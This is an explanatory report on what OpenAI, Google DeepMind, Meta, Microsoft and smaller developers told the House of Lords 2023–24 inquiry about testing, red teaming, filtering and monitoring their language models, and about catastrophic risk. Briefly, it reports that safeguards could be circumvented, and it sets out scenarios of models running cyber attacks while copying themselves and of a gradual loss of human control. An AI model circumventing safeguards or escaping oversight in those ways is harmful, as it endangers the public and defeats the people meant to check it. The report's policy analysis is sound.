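# Frontier AI developers' evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on large language models, 2023–2024

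## The inquiry, its witnesses and the setting in 2023

In July 2023 the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, opened an inquiry into large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It questioned Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and several smaller developers that autumn and obtained written answers from OpenAI in December. It published its findings on 2 February 2024 as *Large language models and generative AI* (HL Paper 54). The evidence is public, so readers can compare what each company told Parliament about keeping its models safe, and about the rules it would accept, with the committee's assessment of the answers. The committee chose to look three years ahead. That period is nearly over, and events have begun to show whether some of the forecasts were right.

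### The basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine what it writes in reply to a given input. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, which is why the witnesses argued at length about who should hold them.

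The committee's report describes LLMs as designed around probability and plausibility, with no built-in regard for factual accuracy. It attributes much of their hallucination, meaning fluent answers that are wrong or invented, to that design. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had made a related point at the first hearing (*Corrected oral evidence*, 12 September 2023). He told members that people expect a digital computer to be correct because it runs on logic, but that a machine that learns from human data will make mistakes that derive from the data. He preferred to call such a machine a "human analogue machine".

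A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time, but the witnesses never agreed on which models qualified. Rob Sherman of Meta complained in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* of 14 November 2023 that "nobody can agree on what it is or is not", which makes it harder to write rules that apply only to frontier models. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully so that its developer can find and fix the faults. In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* of 21 November 2023, Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind described it as getting outside parties to stress-test a system "and see how to make it break". His company also did such testing with its own staff.

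### The committee and its powers

A select committee is a group of members whom the House appoints to investigate a subject. Most committees in the elected House of Commons follow one government department. Those in the Lords take up specialist subjects and draw on their members' expertise and the greater time they have, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. The Communications and Digital Committee covers the media, digital matters and the creative industries, which helps to explain why so much of its AI inquiry dealt with authors and publishers. In 2023 it had thirteen members and was chaired by Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, advised the committee. He also held a post at the Alan Turing Institute, which gave evidence to the inquiry, and he agreed with the institute to stay out of its policy work on the inquiry's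 core topics during that time.

The committee could question witnesses, publish their evidence and recommend action, but it could not make law, fine a company or order a developer to change a model. Its power over witnesses was also limited. Under the 2017 edition of the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders*, a committee may "send for persons, papers and records", but witnesses ordinarily attend voluntarily. A committee issues a formal summons only as a last resort, when someone whose evidence is vital has refused repeated invitations. If the person still refuses, the committee reports the refusal to the House as an apparent contempt. It cannot compel anyone outside the United Kingdom's jurisdiction, and most of the largest AI developers have their headquarters in the United States. Solicitors Journal's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal* notes that the power to send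 for witnesses sounds sweeping but is more complicated in practice.

A committee produces a report in wording agreed by a majority of its members. Members who disagree may propose amendments but may not issue a minority report. The Government has undertaken to reply in writing, if possible within two months, and the House may then debate the report, often on a neutral motion to "take note" of it. The report's effect depends on whether it persuades ministers. UK Parliament's *What did Lords Select Committees do in 2024/25?* presents the LLM inquiry as a success, citing a "positive response" from the Government and continuing work on safety tests for high-risk models. That is Parliament's account of its own committees, and a recommendation that ministers take forward is not yet a legal duty.

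The committee took written and oral evidence. It publishes each written submission under a number, such as LLM0113 for OpenAI's. Organisations have time to draft these submissions and have colleagues and lawyers check them, so they normally give a considered position. Witnesses give oral evidence by answering questions in a public session, which Parliament broadcasts on the web and publishes as a transcript with numbered questions. The sessions are less spontaneous than they look. According to the House of Lords (2018) guide for witnesses, they can expect a list of likely questions in the week before, though members may depart from it, and can make minor corrections to the transcript afterwards. Committees like this one do not take evidence on oath unless the House authorises it. The advantage of a hearing is that members can ask again if they notice an evasive answer.

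Neither form involved any inspection of the models. The committee relied on what the companies said about their own products and on what other witnesses said about the companies. It came closest to direct inspection on 12 December 2023, when it visited Google and the company's health team demonstrated some of its language-model tools.

### From launch to report

The committee opened the inquiry on 7 July 2023 with a call for evidence. SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee launches inquiry into large language models* (2023) reports that the committee asked how the models would develop over three years and what the greatest opportunities and risks were. It also asked whether LLMs needed tailored regulation, what would follow if open-source models multiplied, and whether existing regulators had enough expertise and money to cope. UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the inquiry's web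 page, gives 5 September as the deadline for submissions. Hearings ran from 12 September to 28 November, ending with the minister for AI, Viscount Camrose. Stowell meanwhile wrote to ten regulators, from the communications regulator Ofcom to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, about their staffing, resources and powers.

The committee heard 41 expert witnesses, asked 145 numbered questions and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence. The Government replied on 2 May 2024, three months after the report, according to Parliament's list of the inquiry's publications. The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, when Stowell moved that the House take note of it (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). By then a general election had put Labour in office, so the ministers who had replied to the committee were no longer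 responsible for acting on its report.

The inquiry took place while the Government was changing its approach to AI. In March 2023 it had published a White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which set out policy but had no legal force. Ministers proposed no new AI regulator and expected existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields, using powers they already had. When Stowell opened the first hearing, she said the committee would judge the White Paper: "Is it right, and can our regulators meet what is expected of them?"

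By the summer ministers were paying more attention to the most advanced models, and they set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with a budget of £100 million under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. In September, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords begin inquiry into large language models*, Hogarth told the committee that after eleven weeks the taskforce had ten people with frontier expertise, and that companies would pay such people ten times as much to stay in the private sector. To explain the urgency, he said that the computing power available to a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade, and that he expected about ten models on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4 by the middle of 2024, up from one.

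On 1 and 2 November 2023 the Government hosted ministers from other countries and the heads of leading AI companies at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025), a government body that would test advanced models. Stability AI, Cohere and IBM had appeared before the inquiry in September. Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind appeared just after the summit, and all three praised it or the new institute. Sherman called the summit "a seminal moment", Owen Larter of Microsoft called the institute an important step forward, and Ghahramani hoped it would be "up and running quickly". Their praise committed the companies to little, since the institute had no legal power to demand a model for testing.

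Witnesses also discussed AI policy abroad. Larter recommended that the committee study President Biden's executive order on AI, then two weeks old, and OpenAI cited the voluntary safety commitments that it and other developers had made in July. Jonas Andrulis of the German company Aleph Alpha feared that complying with the European Union's AI Act, still under negotiation, would divert creative energy from innovation.

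The committee was less enthusiastic about the summit's agenda. In its report, it supported the Government's overall approach but found that ministers had "recently pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety", at the expense of commercial opportunity and nearer risks. Stowell had leaned towards this view since the launch, when she warned against letting "the most scary of predictions" distract from more pressing concerns, although in the same statement she also warned against jumping to conclusions amid the hype.

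### The developers who gave evidence

Appendix 2 of the committee's report lists every witness. The companies and organisations on it that build language models or distribute them were these:

| Developer | Witness | Oral evidence | Written evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None appeared | None | LLM0113 |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Zoubin Ghahramani, vice-president of research | 21 November 2023 | LLM0095 |
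| Meta | Rob Sherman, vice-president and deputy chief privacy officer for policy | 14 November 2023 | LLM0093 |
| Microsoft | Owen Larter, director of public policy, Office for Responsible AI | 14 November 2023 | LLM0087 |
| Stability AI | Ben Brooks, head of public policy | 12 September 2023 | LLM0078 |
| Cohere | Phil Blunsom, chief scientist | 19 September 2023 | None |
| IBM | Peter Waggett, UK director of research | 19 September 2023 | None |
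| Hugging Face | Irene Solaiman, head of global policy | 8 November 2023 | LLM0019 |
| Mozilla.ai | Moez Draief, managing director | 8 November 2023 | None |
| Aleph Alpha | Jonas Andrulis, founder and chief executive | 21 November 2023 | None |

Anthropic, one of the leading developers, gave neither written nor oral evidence to the inquiry and is not listed in the appendix. Its model, Claude, does appear in the report's chart of example products.

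The make-up of the panels affected what each witness had to answer. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* of 19 September 2023 lists Cohere's Blunsom alongside Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and a prominent critic of the industry's approach to safety. IBM's Waggett shared the other session that day with a telecoms company, a media start-up and an investor. The *Corrected oral evidence* of 8 November 2023 lists Mozilla.ai and Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models, with a professor of safety-critical systems and an AI auditing firm. Only Meta and Microsoft had a hearing to themselves. Stowell introduced them as firms with different business models and perhaps different views on regulation, and the members spent much of the session drawing out those differences.

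OpenAI was also due to be questioned. On 17 November the committee announced, in the House of Lords' *Lords Committee to quiz OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Aleph Alpha* (2023), that Sandro Gianella, OpenAI's head of European policy and partnerships, would appear the following Tuesday. The same day, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned, and the company's leadership was still unsettled on the day of the hearing. Stowell told viewers, without elaborating, that OpenAI was absent "for reasons that I think are apparent to all of us", and added that she expected the company "to honour its commitment to this committee".

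On 5 December OpenAI sent five pages of written answers to four questions, on the future of the models, catastrophic risk, regulation and copyright. The questions followed the agenda for the cancelled appearance fairly closely, with some omissions. The notice of 17 November had listed a discussion of how to fix hallucinations, but the written questions did not include one. Stowell had also meant to ask whether OpenAI would carry out a reported threat to stop operating in the EU because of the AI Act. She put a version of the question to Andrulis instead, and OpenAI's submission does not address it.

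More importantly, the committee lost the chance to ask follow-up questions. For instance, OpenAI wrote that it supported policy efforts on independent red teaming, but did not make clear whether it wanted the law to require such tests. A member could have asked Gianella this in person. OpenAI's product had prompted much of the public interest in LLMs, yet the company was the only one of the four largest developers in the inquiry that never answered a question in public.

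### Copyright

Copyright took up much of the questioning and most of the press coverage, beginning with Computer Weekly's *Microsoft and Meta quizzed on AI copyright*. Lord Foster of Bath told the two companies that a developer who copies protected text to train a commercial model plainly needs a licence under UK law, and repeatedly asked Larter whether the creator should be paid. Larter never answered yes or no. He pointed to the exceptions for text and data mining in the EU and Japan, and argued that if data became hard to obtain, only very large companies could train models. Sherman was wary of making developers negotiate separately with individual rightsholders. A week later Ghahramani defended opt-outs, which let a website's owner tell Google's software not to collect its pages for training, and said that no automatic check could establish whether a given text was in copyright. He and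 Sherman both said they were not experts in copyright law, which limited what members could learn from them. OpenAI went furthest, writing that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", because copyright covers almost everything people write, including forum posts and scraps of code. The statement made headlines in January 2024, including PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it's 'impossible' to create ChatGPT without copyrighted content*, a couple of weeks after the New York Times had sued the company. Needing the material does not give developers a right to use it without paying; for that, OpenAI relied on its separate view that copyright law does not forbid training. The committee was unconvinced. It found the law complex but the principle clear, and accused some technology firms of using protected work without permission for vast financial reward.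 It told the Government to settle the dispute, by legislation if necessary, and to give rightsholders a way to check training data. The Government's reply did not satisfy Stowell. Wiggin's *Generative AI and LLMs* reported that she wrote back in May 2024, calling the Government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating".

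## How the developers said they make and test their models safely

The four largest developers in the inquiry described broadly the same process. They select the training text, train the model further on people's judgements of its answers, have testers attack it before release, filter its output, watch how customers use it and publish documents about its limits. Each step catches some faults and misses others, so the companies combine them. Rob Sherman of Meta spoke of "multiple layers of protection" against misinformation. None of the four told the committee how often any of these steps worked.

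### Choosing the training data

A developer begins by collecting text, much of it from the public web, and discarding part of it. Filtering programs search for duplicates, abusive material and personal details, which a model could otherwise reproduce. Sherman told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 14 November 2023 that any company deploying an LLM should remove private information from the data and ensure the rest is "safe and suitable". OpenAI's *Written evidence (LLM0113)* lists three sources of data for the models behind ChatGPT: public information on the internet, material licensed from third parties, and information from users and the company's human trainers. OpenAI gave this list in its answer on copyright and did not explain how it cleans the data.

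Filters cannot catch everything in a collection of that size. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded in its report that safeguards to stop models repeating personal data from their training were under development but "not robust". Mistakes at this stage are also hard to undo. Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind told the committee on 21 November that developers could not yet completely remove the influence of a single piece of data from a trained model. Developers regularly retrain their models on fresh data, so a correction may have to wait for the next version.

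Strict data selection also has drawbacks. Owen Larter of Microsoft argued that developers need broad and representative data for their systems to work well for different groups of people, and that a shortage of good data would harm safety as well as performance. He was answering questions about copyright, and the argument also supported Microsoft's case for wide access to text. But Ghahramani, too, saw little prospect of making models safer by training them on less data. When Lord Hall of Birkenhead asked whether developers could reduce hallucination by limiting a model to material they knew to be sound, Ghahramani replied that larger datasets improve general performance and that larger models tend to hallucinate a little less, although size was "not a panacea". Google trained a general model on a vast amount of text, then adjusted it with a smaller, better set for a particular use such as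 medicine or law. The second set shapes the model's behaviour in that field, but the model also retains what it learned from the first.

### Training on human feedback

A model fresh from this first stage continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with another question in the same style. Six researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, including Bean and Kirk, wrote in *Written evidence (LLM0074)* that the wording of a prompt can easily confuse a base model, while a model tuned on instructions and human feedback predicts much more accurately what the user wants.

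The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI listed among its steps before any release. People read alternative answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, so that a computer can score answers faster than people can judge them. The developer then adjusts the LLM's weights so that its answers score higher. Sherman described the result as "telling the model how to behave and not behave". If the people marking the answers prefer a refusal when someone asks for help with a crime, the LLM learns to refuse such requests.

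The model learns a tendency, which an unfamiliar request may not trigger. The training does not reliably delete the underlying knowledge from the weights. It also does not make a model truthful, because people can approve a confident answer that they cannot check. Lord Kamall asked whether developers could train a system to say "I don't know". Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said they could, but called it "a bit of a hack", because the models are not built to track truth.

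Someone must also choose which answers count as good. Bean and colleagues argued that private companies now make these choices for millions of people and have their own incentives to act as "quasi-governments". They said the decision could be shared by letting the state set some values, consulting the public, or letting users adjust a model within limits, and they expected a country to need some of each. They also warned that developers lose nuance whenever they turn a general idea of safety into particular measurements and practices. Andrulis objected on commercial grounds, saying that tuning a model towards one standard of good behaviour can drastically limit its usefulness elsewhere. He said his customers in the entertainment business had little reason to worry about an insulting line of dialogue. A model can also fail by refusing too much, so Bean and colleagues wanted tests to count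 harmless requests wrongly blocked as well as harmful ones let through.

### Testing before release

Developers test a trained model in two main ways. In a capability evaluation, they give it tasks to find out whether it can do something dangerous, such as help to build a weapon. In red teaming, people try any means they can think of to make it behave harmfully. The developer then retrains the model or adds a safeguard, and ideally the testers repeat their tests.

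OpenAI wrote that before releasing any new system it carries out "rigorous testing" and asks outside experts for feedback. It was also building evaluations for dangerous capabilities, from simple automated checks to intensive examinations by human specialists, and had formed a team to write a Preparedness Framework that would organise this work. It admitted that the science of measuring the risks of the most advanced systems was "still nascent". It said outside experts should validate its approach to safety and that its decisions should be "informed at least in part" by independent assessments, wording that leaves the final decision to the company.

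Ghahramani began by saying that Google DeepMind had produced a taxonomy of the risks of language models in 2021, which tried to cover every aspect of the subject. Such a taxonomy helps testers decide where to look, though it cannot include harms that nobody has foreseen. He named bias, misinformation, toxic content and phishing as present risks, and said that a future model with access to a person's bank account and the ability to book a flight "can also go terribly wrong". After he mentioned the company's internal and external red teams, Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie asked him whether anyone could have enough confidence in self-testing or red teaming before release. He replied that the work has to continue after release, and pointed to Google Search, where people ask how to make a bomb or whether they should take a drug if they have a particular medical condition. He gave a reasonable description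 of the company's practice but did not say how much confidence the tests deserved.

Meta gave the most specific account of a single model. Sherman said that the company's experts had tested Llama 2, the LLM it released in July 2023, for risks to privacy and safety and for whether it could help with biological weapons. Outsiders whom Meta had not engaged had also probed it. He called this kind of pressure testing "a proven way" of making sure the technology is beneficial. He did not report what the testers found, and members did not ask. Staff can find and fix faults before a model is released, but the public can usually test it only afterwards.

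Larter spoke less about Microsoft's own tests than about those a future licence should require. He treated the design of good tests as an unsolved problem, asking how developers could come up with "effective red teaming and systematic evaluations" of highly capable models. Microsoft (2023) had given more detail outside the inquiry in July 2023, when it promised that qualified experts independent of the product teams would red-team its high-risk systems before deployment, and that it would share summaries with key stakeholders where appropriate. It said its red teams combined expertise in privacy, security and fairness. For the Bletchley summit that autumn, Microsoft (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI. The two companies had agreed capability thresholds, and a model that reached one would go to the board for review before its first release. They had used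 the process for GPT-4. The board separated reviewers from the engineers who wanted to ship a product, but both companies on it had a commercial interest in the model.

Testing can find faults but cannot prove that none remain. The result depends on who the testers are, how long they have and which version they examine. Bean and colleagues explained that developers collect so much text from the internet that the questions and answers in benchmarks, or standard question sets, may already be in the training data. A model can then repeat what it has read instead of solving the problem. Many narrow benchmarks also "saturate quickly", meaning that models soon reach high scores and readers become too confident in them. The researchers recommended wide suites of tests, frequent updates with new data, and a mixture of realistic and deliberately hostile cases.

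Dame Angela McLean, the Government's Chief Scientific Adviser, told the committee that no AI test yet came close to even the first stage of a medical trial.

### Filters, and the difference between a model and a system

Most people use an LLM through a product that also contains other software, such as an output filter, which checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks it if it looks harmful. Sherman called this layer "particularly critical" for a company with a global platform. Meta also looks for harmful posts on its services and removes them, whether or not a machine wrote them. It later offered some of the same protection to other developers. In a submission to a United States government consultation, Meta (2024) described Llama Guard, a free safeguard that developers can combine with its models to increase safety "at the system level".

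Ghahramani used the same distinction to argue for rules on particular uses, such as medicine or self-driving cars. He agreed with Lord Hall that transparency was important, but said it was not a cure-all, because "systems are not models". Someone who knew the value of every weight in a model would still not know its effect on the public, which depends on the finished system, with its guard rails and security stops, and on the setting in which people use it.

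Ghahramani described several of Google's measures against hallucination. When the company released its chatbot Bard, it added a button that let users check an answer with an ordinary search. Bard also showed several drafts, which sometimes contradicted one another, to discourage people from relying on any of them. Google later added links to original sources, a practice known as grounding or attribution. Ghahramani also described an automatic fact-checker that compares a first draft with sources and removes unsupported claims within a few seconds. All of these measures can reduce the harm from a false answer without changing the model that wrote it. However, the links are less useful if nobody follows them, and the fact-checker also makes mistakes. Ghahramani added that people sometimes cannot agree on the facts.

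Andrulis, who spoke for a smaller company, Aleph Alpha, similarly thought that every risk assessment should look at the application. Aleph Alpha had built a tool to show users which information supported an answer and which contradicted it. But Andrulis wanted more openness about the technology than Ghahramani did. He complained that businesses were relying on models hidden behind another company's interface, with no way to see what those models did.

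That complaint exposes a gap in Ghahramani's argument. He was right that the public would learn very little from a list of weights. But a deployer, meaning a company that builds a product or service on someone else's model, can use a list of the data the developer used, the tests it ran and the failures it found. Zoë Webster of the telecoms company BT told the inquiry that her firm feared being held accountable for a model without knowing what its developer had trained it on, how they had tested it or what its limits were. Microsoft described the reverse problem in its written submission, LLM0087, which the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee quotes in its report. It argued that developers could not "mitigate the risks of the many different downstream use cases" that they could barely see. A proper test of the system therefore needs the developer's knowledge of the model and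 the deployer's knowledge of how it is used.

A test of the complete product estimates what an ordinary user will experience, while a test of the model alone estimates what someone could do with it if the other safeguards failed or were missing. They may be missing when a developer publishes the weights, because the person who downloads them can choose not to install a filter. A company that reports only one of these tests leaves out part of the risk.

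A stricter filter blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless requests, so the company running it has to choose how many errors of each kind to accept. The choice is hardest where harmful and harmless text look alike. A false news report can be as calm and well written as a true one, so a filter that reads only the report may be unable to tell them apart.

### Monitoring after release

OpenAI told the committee that it continued to invest in systems to detect and address misuse. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can look for suspicious patterns in the requests it receives and close the accounts responsible. It can act only after those requests begin to arrive, and it cannot monitor copies of the model that run on other people's computers.

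OpenAI said in its submission that it was using GPT-4 to cut the time that some safety processes take "from months to hours". It linked to a post on its website about using GPT-4 for content moderation, the work of deciding which material breaks a service's rules, so the saving does not appear to concern testing new models for dangerous abilities. Faster moderation is useful because a company can correct a badly drafted rule the same day. But OpenAI gave no figure for accuracy, and a model used to moderate content may miss the same problems as the model that produced it.

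Ghahramani valued feedback from users, including the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath an answer. Such feedback is useful for finding answers that disappoint people, but it is a poor way to find misuse, because someone who asked for harmful instructions and received them has no reason to complain.

The three large companies that appeared in person also spoke about marking AI-generated content. Meta put a visible label on pictures from its image generator, and its researchers had developed an invisible one called Stable Signature. Google DeepMind had just extended SynthID, which hides a code in images, to audio. Microsoft used a standard that records the origin of a picture or recording and any changes made to it. Sherman conceded that such labels do not solve the problem of misinformation, since people who spread it often present genuine material in a false context. The inquiry was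 about language models, but none of the three witnesses described a way of marking text, and nobody raised this more basic difficulty.

### What the companies publish

Developers describe their models in public documents such as model cards and system cards. A model card is a short account of how a model works, how its developer built it and how people should use it. A system card covers the product around the model. Sherman said Meta had committed to system cards and had published a paper on Llama 2 and guidance for deployers when it released the model. OpenAI listed public reporting of capabilities and limitations among the voluntary commitments it had made in July 2023.

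Larter said that Microsoft's transparency notes set out what a service can and cannot do, which uses it is unsuited to and which conditions affect its performance. Their main readers are customers who build on Microsoft's services. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists the material the company issued in 2023, including a note on deploying OpenAI's models responsibly through Microsoft's cloud and a case study on red teaming applications built on LLMs.

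Larter connected these documents to the principle that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk of a use. An AI system that recommends music needs few safeguards, he said, while one that helps decide who receives a loan or a university place needs a "higher set of safeguards" and thorough testing for that purpose. The principle is sensible, and the other companies accepted versions of it. It leaves open who decides that a use is high-risk, and what happens when a customer uses a general-purpose model for something its developer advised against, since a note can warn against such a use but cannot prevent it.

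Outsiders can use documents of this kind to check a company's claims if they are published in time. In August 2025 sixty British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the late safety report for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Critics had complained that the company released a preview of the model without a system card. Google DeepMind said it stood by its testing and reporting, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through "rigorous safety checks" by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can test a model before release and publish the results afterwards. Until it publishes them, users have to rely on the company's assurance that the tests went well.

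### The accounts compared

OpenAI's submission and the oral evidence of the other three companies compare as follows.

| Developer | Before release | In use and after release | Who checks | Result that would stop a release | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testing, human feedback, evaluations under development | Monitoring for misuse | Own staff and outside experts | None named | Description and links to its own posts; one claim about speed |
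| Google DeepMind | Taxonomy of risks, red teaming | Source links, fact-checking, user feedback | Own staff and outside testers | None named | Description and examples from its products |
| Meta | Data cleaning, reinforcement learning, red teaming of Llama 2 | Output filters, removal of harmful posts | Own experts and the wider community | None named, though it had withheld a voice model | Description; reference to its published Llama 2 paper |
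| Microsoft | Testing in proportion to the risk of the use | Transparency notes, labels on AI-made images and audio | Not specified at the hearing | None named | Description; reference to its published notes |

None of the companies fully explained what a test would have to show before they held a model back. Sherman came closest. He said that the response to a risk might include "not releasing or releasing in a more limited way", and mentioned voice technology that Meta's researchers had built and the company had decided not to make open source. He did not name it, but his description fits Voicebox, a program that reproduces human voices. NPR's *Meta president of global affairs Nick Clegg expresses confidence* reported that Meta had scrapped plans for an open version because the company feared that people would use it to deceive. The case is evidence that a developer will sometimes hold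 something back, but it does not show what standard Meta applied, or whether the company would apply it to a product that mattered more to its business.

Microsoft's thresholds with OpenAI were more formal, but reaching one led to a review and did not automatically block the release. The lack of an accepted pass mark was part of the difficulty. Adriano Koshiyama of the audit firm Holistic AI told the committee that it would be hard to agree on one, particularly as developers have the skill to build safeguards while their customers bear most of the consequences when the safeguards fail. In its paper for the Bletchley summit, the Government acknowledged that there were no standard safety benchmarks and that companies had little market incentive to provide guardrails. Some developers have since set clearer markers. Google now describes a framework based on "Critical Capability Levels", the points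 at which a model's abilities could mean a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no action.

### How well the safeguards worked

The committee concluded that most models had some safeguards, "but these are not robust and can be circumvented". It based this finding on evidence from Lyric Jain, chief executive of the counter-disinformation company Logically, and on a New Scientist article about harmful advice from GPT-4. It also cited written evidence from Microsoft and Google, among other sources, when it said that models in 2023 still hallucinated, showed bias, repeated private data and struggled with tasks of several steps.

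Jain, who appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 19 September 2023, also gave the only figure for how well safeguards worked. The committee's report records his statement that they were stopping only 15 per cent of prompts related to disinformation. He estimated that the Russian campaign aimed at the 2016 American election had cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now generate comparable material for $1,000.

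The committee gave no method for the 15 per cent figure. Its report does not identify the models, the number of prompts or the date of the test, say whether the models were producing text or images, or define a blocked prompt. The missing definition matters because many requests that would help a propagandist would also help a novelist or a teacher, and a model that answers them has not necessarily failed. Jain's company works against disinformation, so he knew the subject well but also had a commercial interest in it. The figure is a reason to doubt that safeguards were working well against disinformation in 2023. It cannot be used to rank the four companies, and it is weak evidence of how models handled requests that are easier to recognise as dangerous, such as those for help with a weapon.

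Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who appeared beside Jain, thought that better filters and more testing would not be enough. He thought developers were building systems and then trying to make them safe, when they should have set out to build safe systems. "It just does not work to do it after the fact," he said. He compared LLM developers with the operators of nuclear power stations, who have to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, pointed to aviation, where engineers design software so that they can find faults quickly. The committee noted that they had traced the bug behind a 2014 failure of British air traffic control within 45 minutes. McDermid did not believe that anyone could yet analyse an LLM in that way.

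The developers expected steady improvement instead. OpenAI wrote that capability and safety would continue to improve "in tandem", and Larter said that hallucination had already become less of a problem over the previous year. They could fairly reply to Russell that data selection and human feedback are part of how they build a model, not additions to a finished one. His objection would still stand, because a developer can use both methods without knowing, before release, how often the model will do something harmful. The committee leaned towards Russell's view and asked the AI Safety Institute to set out ways of encouraging developers to build systems that are "safe by design" rather than depend on guardrails added later.

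Official testers have examined many more models since then. The Government said in a parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, had tested over 30 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The institute assesses safeguards and suggests improvements, and the Government said that its findings lead to "tangible changes" before models reach the public. A minister gave the Lords a similar total on 29 January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), and credited close collaboration with the AI companies. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes stronger reviews before release and a rewritten internal standard that is easier to adapt to new risks.

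The Government's statements indicate that outside experts now test important models before release, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they should. They also suggest that the companies' internal testing was not sufficient alone. If the institute's findings led developers to change their models, the developers had either missed those weaknesses or not yet dealt with them. The total of 30 models does not show how often the safeguards held or whether Jain's 15 per cent would be higher today.

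## Catastrophic risk and the search for warning signs

The committee asked whether a future language model could contribute to a disaster, and whether anyone would notice the danger in time. No witness could point to an agreed warning sign. The committee nonetheless judged in February 2024 that a catastrophe was unlikely within three years. Developers have since published thresholds meant to give such warnings. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out that a new model had reached the company's highest threshold for cyber attacks.

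### The committee's scale of risk

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found "little consistency in terms or methods" in writing about AI risk. It therefore borrowed a scale from the National Risk Register, the Government's public assessment of the most serious emergencies the UK could face.

| Level | Economic cost, in pounds | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Millions | 1 to 8 | 1 to 17 |
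| Limited | Tens of millions | 9 to 40 | 18 to 80 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41 to 200 | 81 to 400 |
| Significant | Billions | 201 to 1,000 | 400 to 2,000 |
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |

The committee expected the most immediate security risks from LLMs to fall between minor and moderate. By comparison, the WannaCry cyber attack of 2017, which hit 30 per cent of National Health Service trusts and cost £92 million, would rank by cost only as a limited event. The committee thought LLMs would mostly help people who already meant harm to do more of it, through phishing, propaganda, faked images of child abuse and disinformation. Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group, supported this view at the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee hearing of 19 September 2023. His company saw little or no direct evidence of AI in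 the incidents it handled, and its research suggested that attackers gained slightly in efficiency and capability. He added that even a moderate gain deserved attention, because ransomware had already made the background risk much worse.

The committee described three plausible routes to catastrophe. In the first, a model helps someone make and release a chemical or biological agent. Researchers had reported in June 2023 that LLMs could identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explain how to engineer them and suggest suppliers unlikely to raise an alarm. The attacker would still need some expertise, the right materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory. In the second, models become able to carry out advanced cyber attacks with little supervision, perhaps while improving or copying themselves. In the third, a model connected to the water, gas or electricity network fails suddenly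 without anyone intending harm, and engineers struggle to repair it because they cannot trace how it reached its decisions.

Existential risk, meaning a global threat to human life, was a separate category outside the table. The committee's baseline scenario was a gradual loss of control, in which governments and companies adopt extremely capable systems for political, economic or military advantage and hand them more and more decisions. A disaster could kill thousands of people without coming close to threatening human life globally, so a person can consistently worry about catastrophe and dismiss the risk of extinction.

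The committee was less careful about the lower boundary of catastrophe. In one paragraph it described a catastrophe as over 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" more than £10 billion in damage, but its forecast referred to thousands of deaths *and* tens of billions of pounds. A cyber attack that cost £20 billion and killed nobody would meet the definition but arguably fall outside the forecast.

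### The question about warning indicators

At the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee hearing of 21 November 2023, Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie said that medicine and biology had established terms and indicators for their risks, while AI seemed to have none. She asked Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha what people should look for. He first compared AI with computing and the internet, which had also brought dangers, and said that "risk" could mean anything from a rude word to automated blackmail.

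Fraser then asked him whether credible indicators existed for the next generation of models. "That is difficult," he replied. He said researchers had some ideas about what could go wrong and how to look for it, but models had already done things that some of the best people in the field had considered impossible. He added that everybody agreed that "we are not 100% sure that we have everything under control".

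Fraser asked Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind how quickly companies and governments should agree on safety standards. He said that everyone had to keep watching both present and longer-term risks, and that having third parties such as the AI Safety Institute assess models was "incredibly valuable". When she pressed him on timing, he said he hoped the institute would start soon and that Google was already working on the problem. He gave neither a date nor an indicator. Because Fraser had not asked him for an indicator, his answer is weaker evidence that Google DeepMind had none than Andrulis's answer is for his own company.

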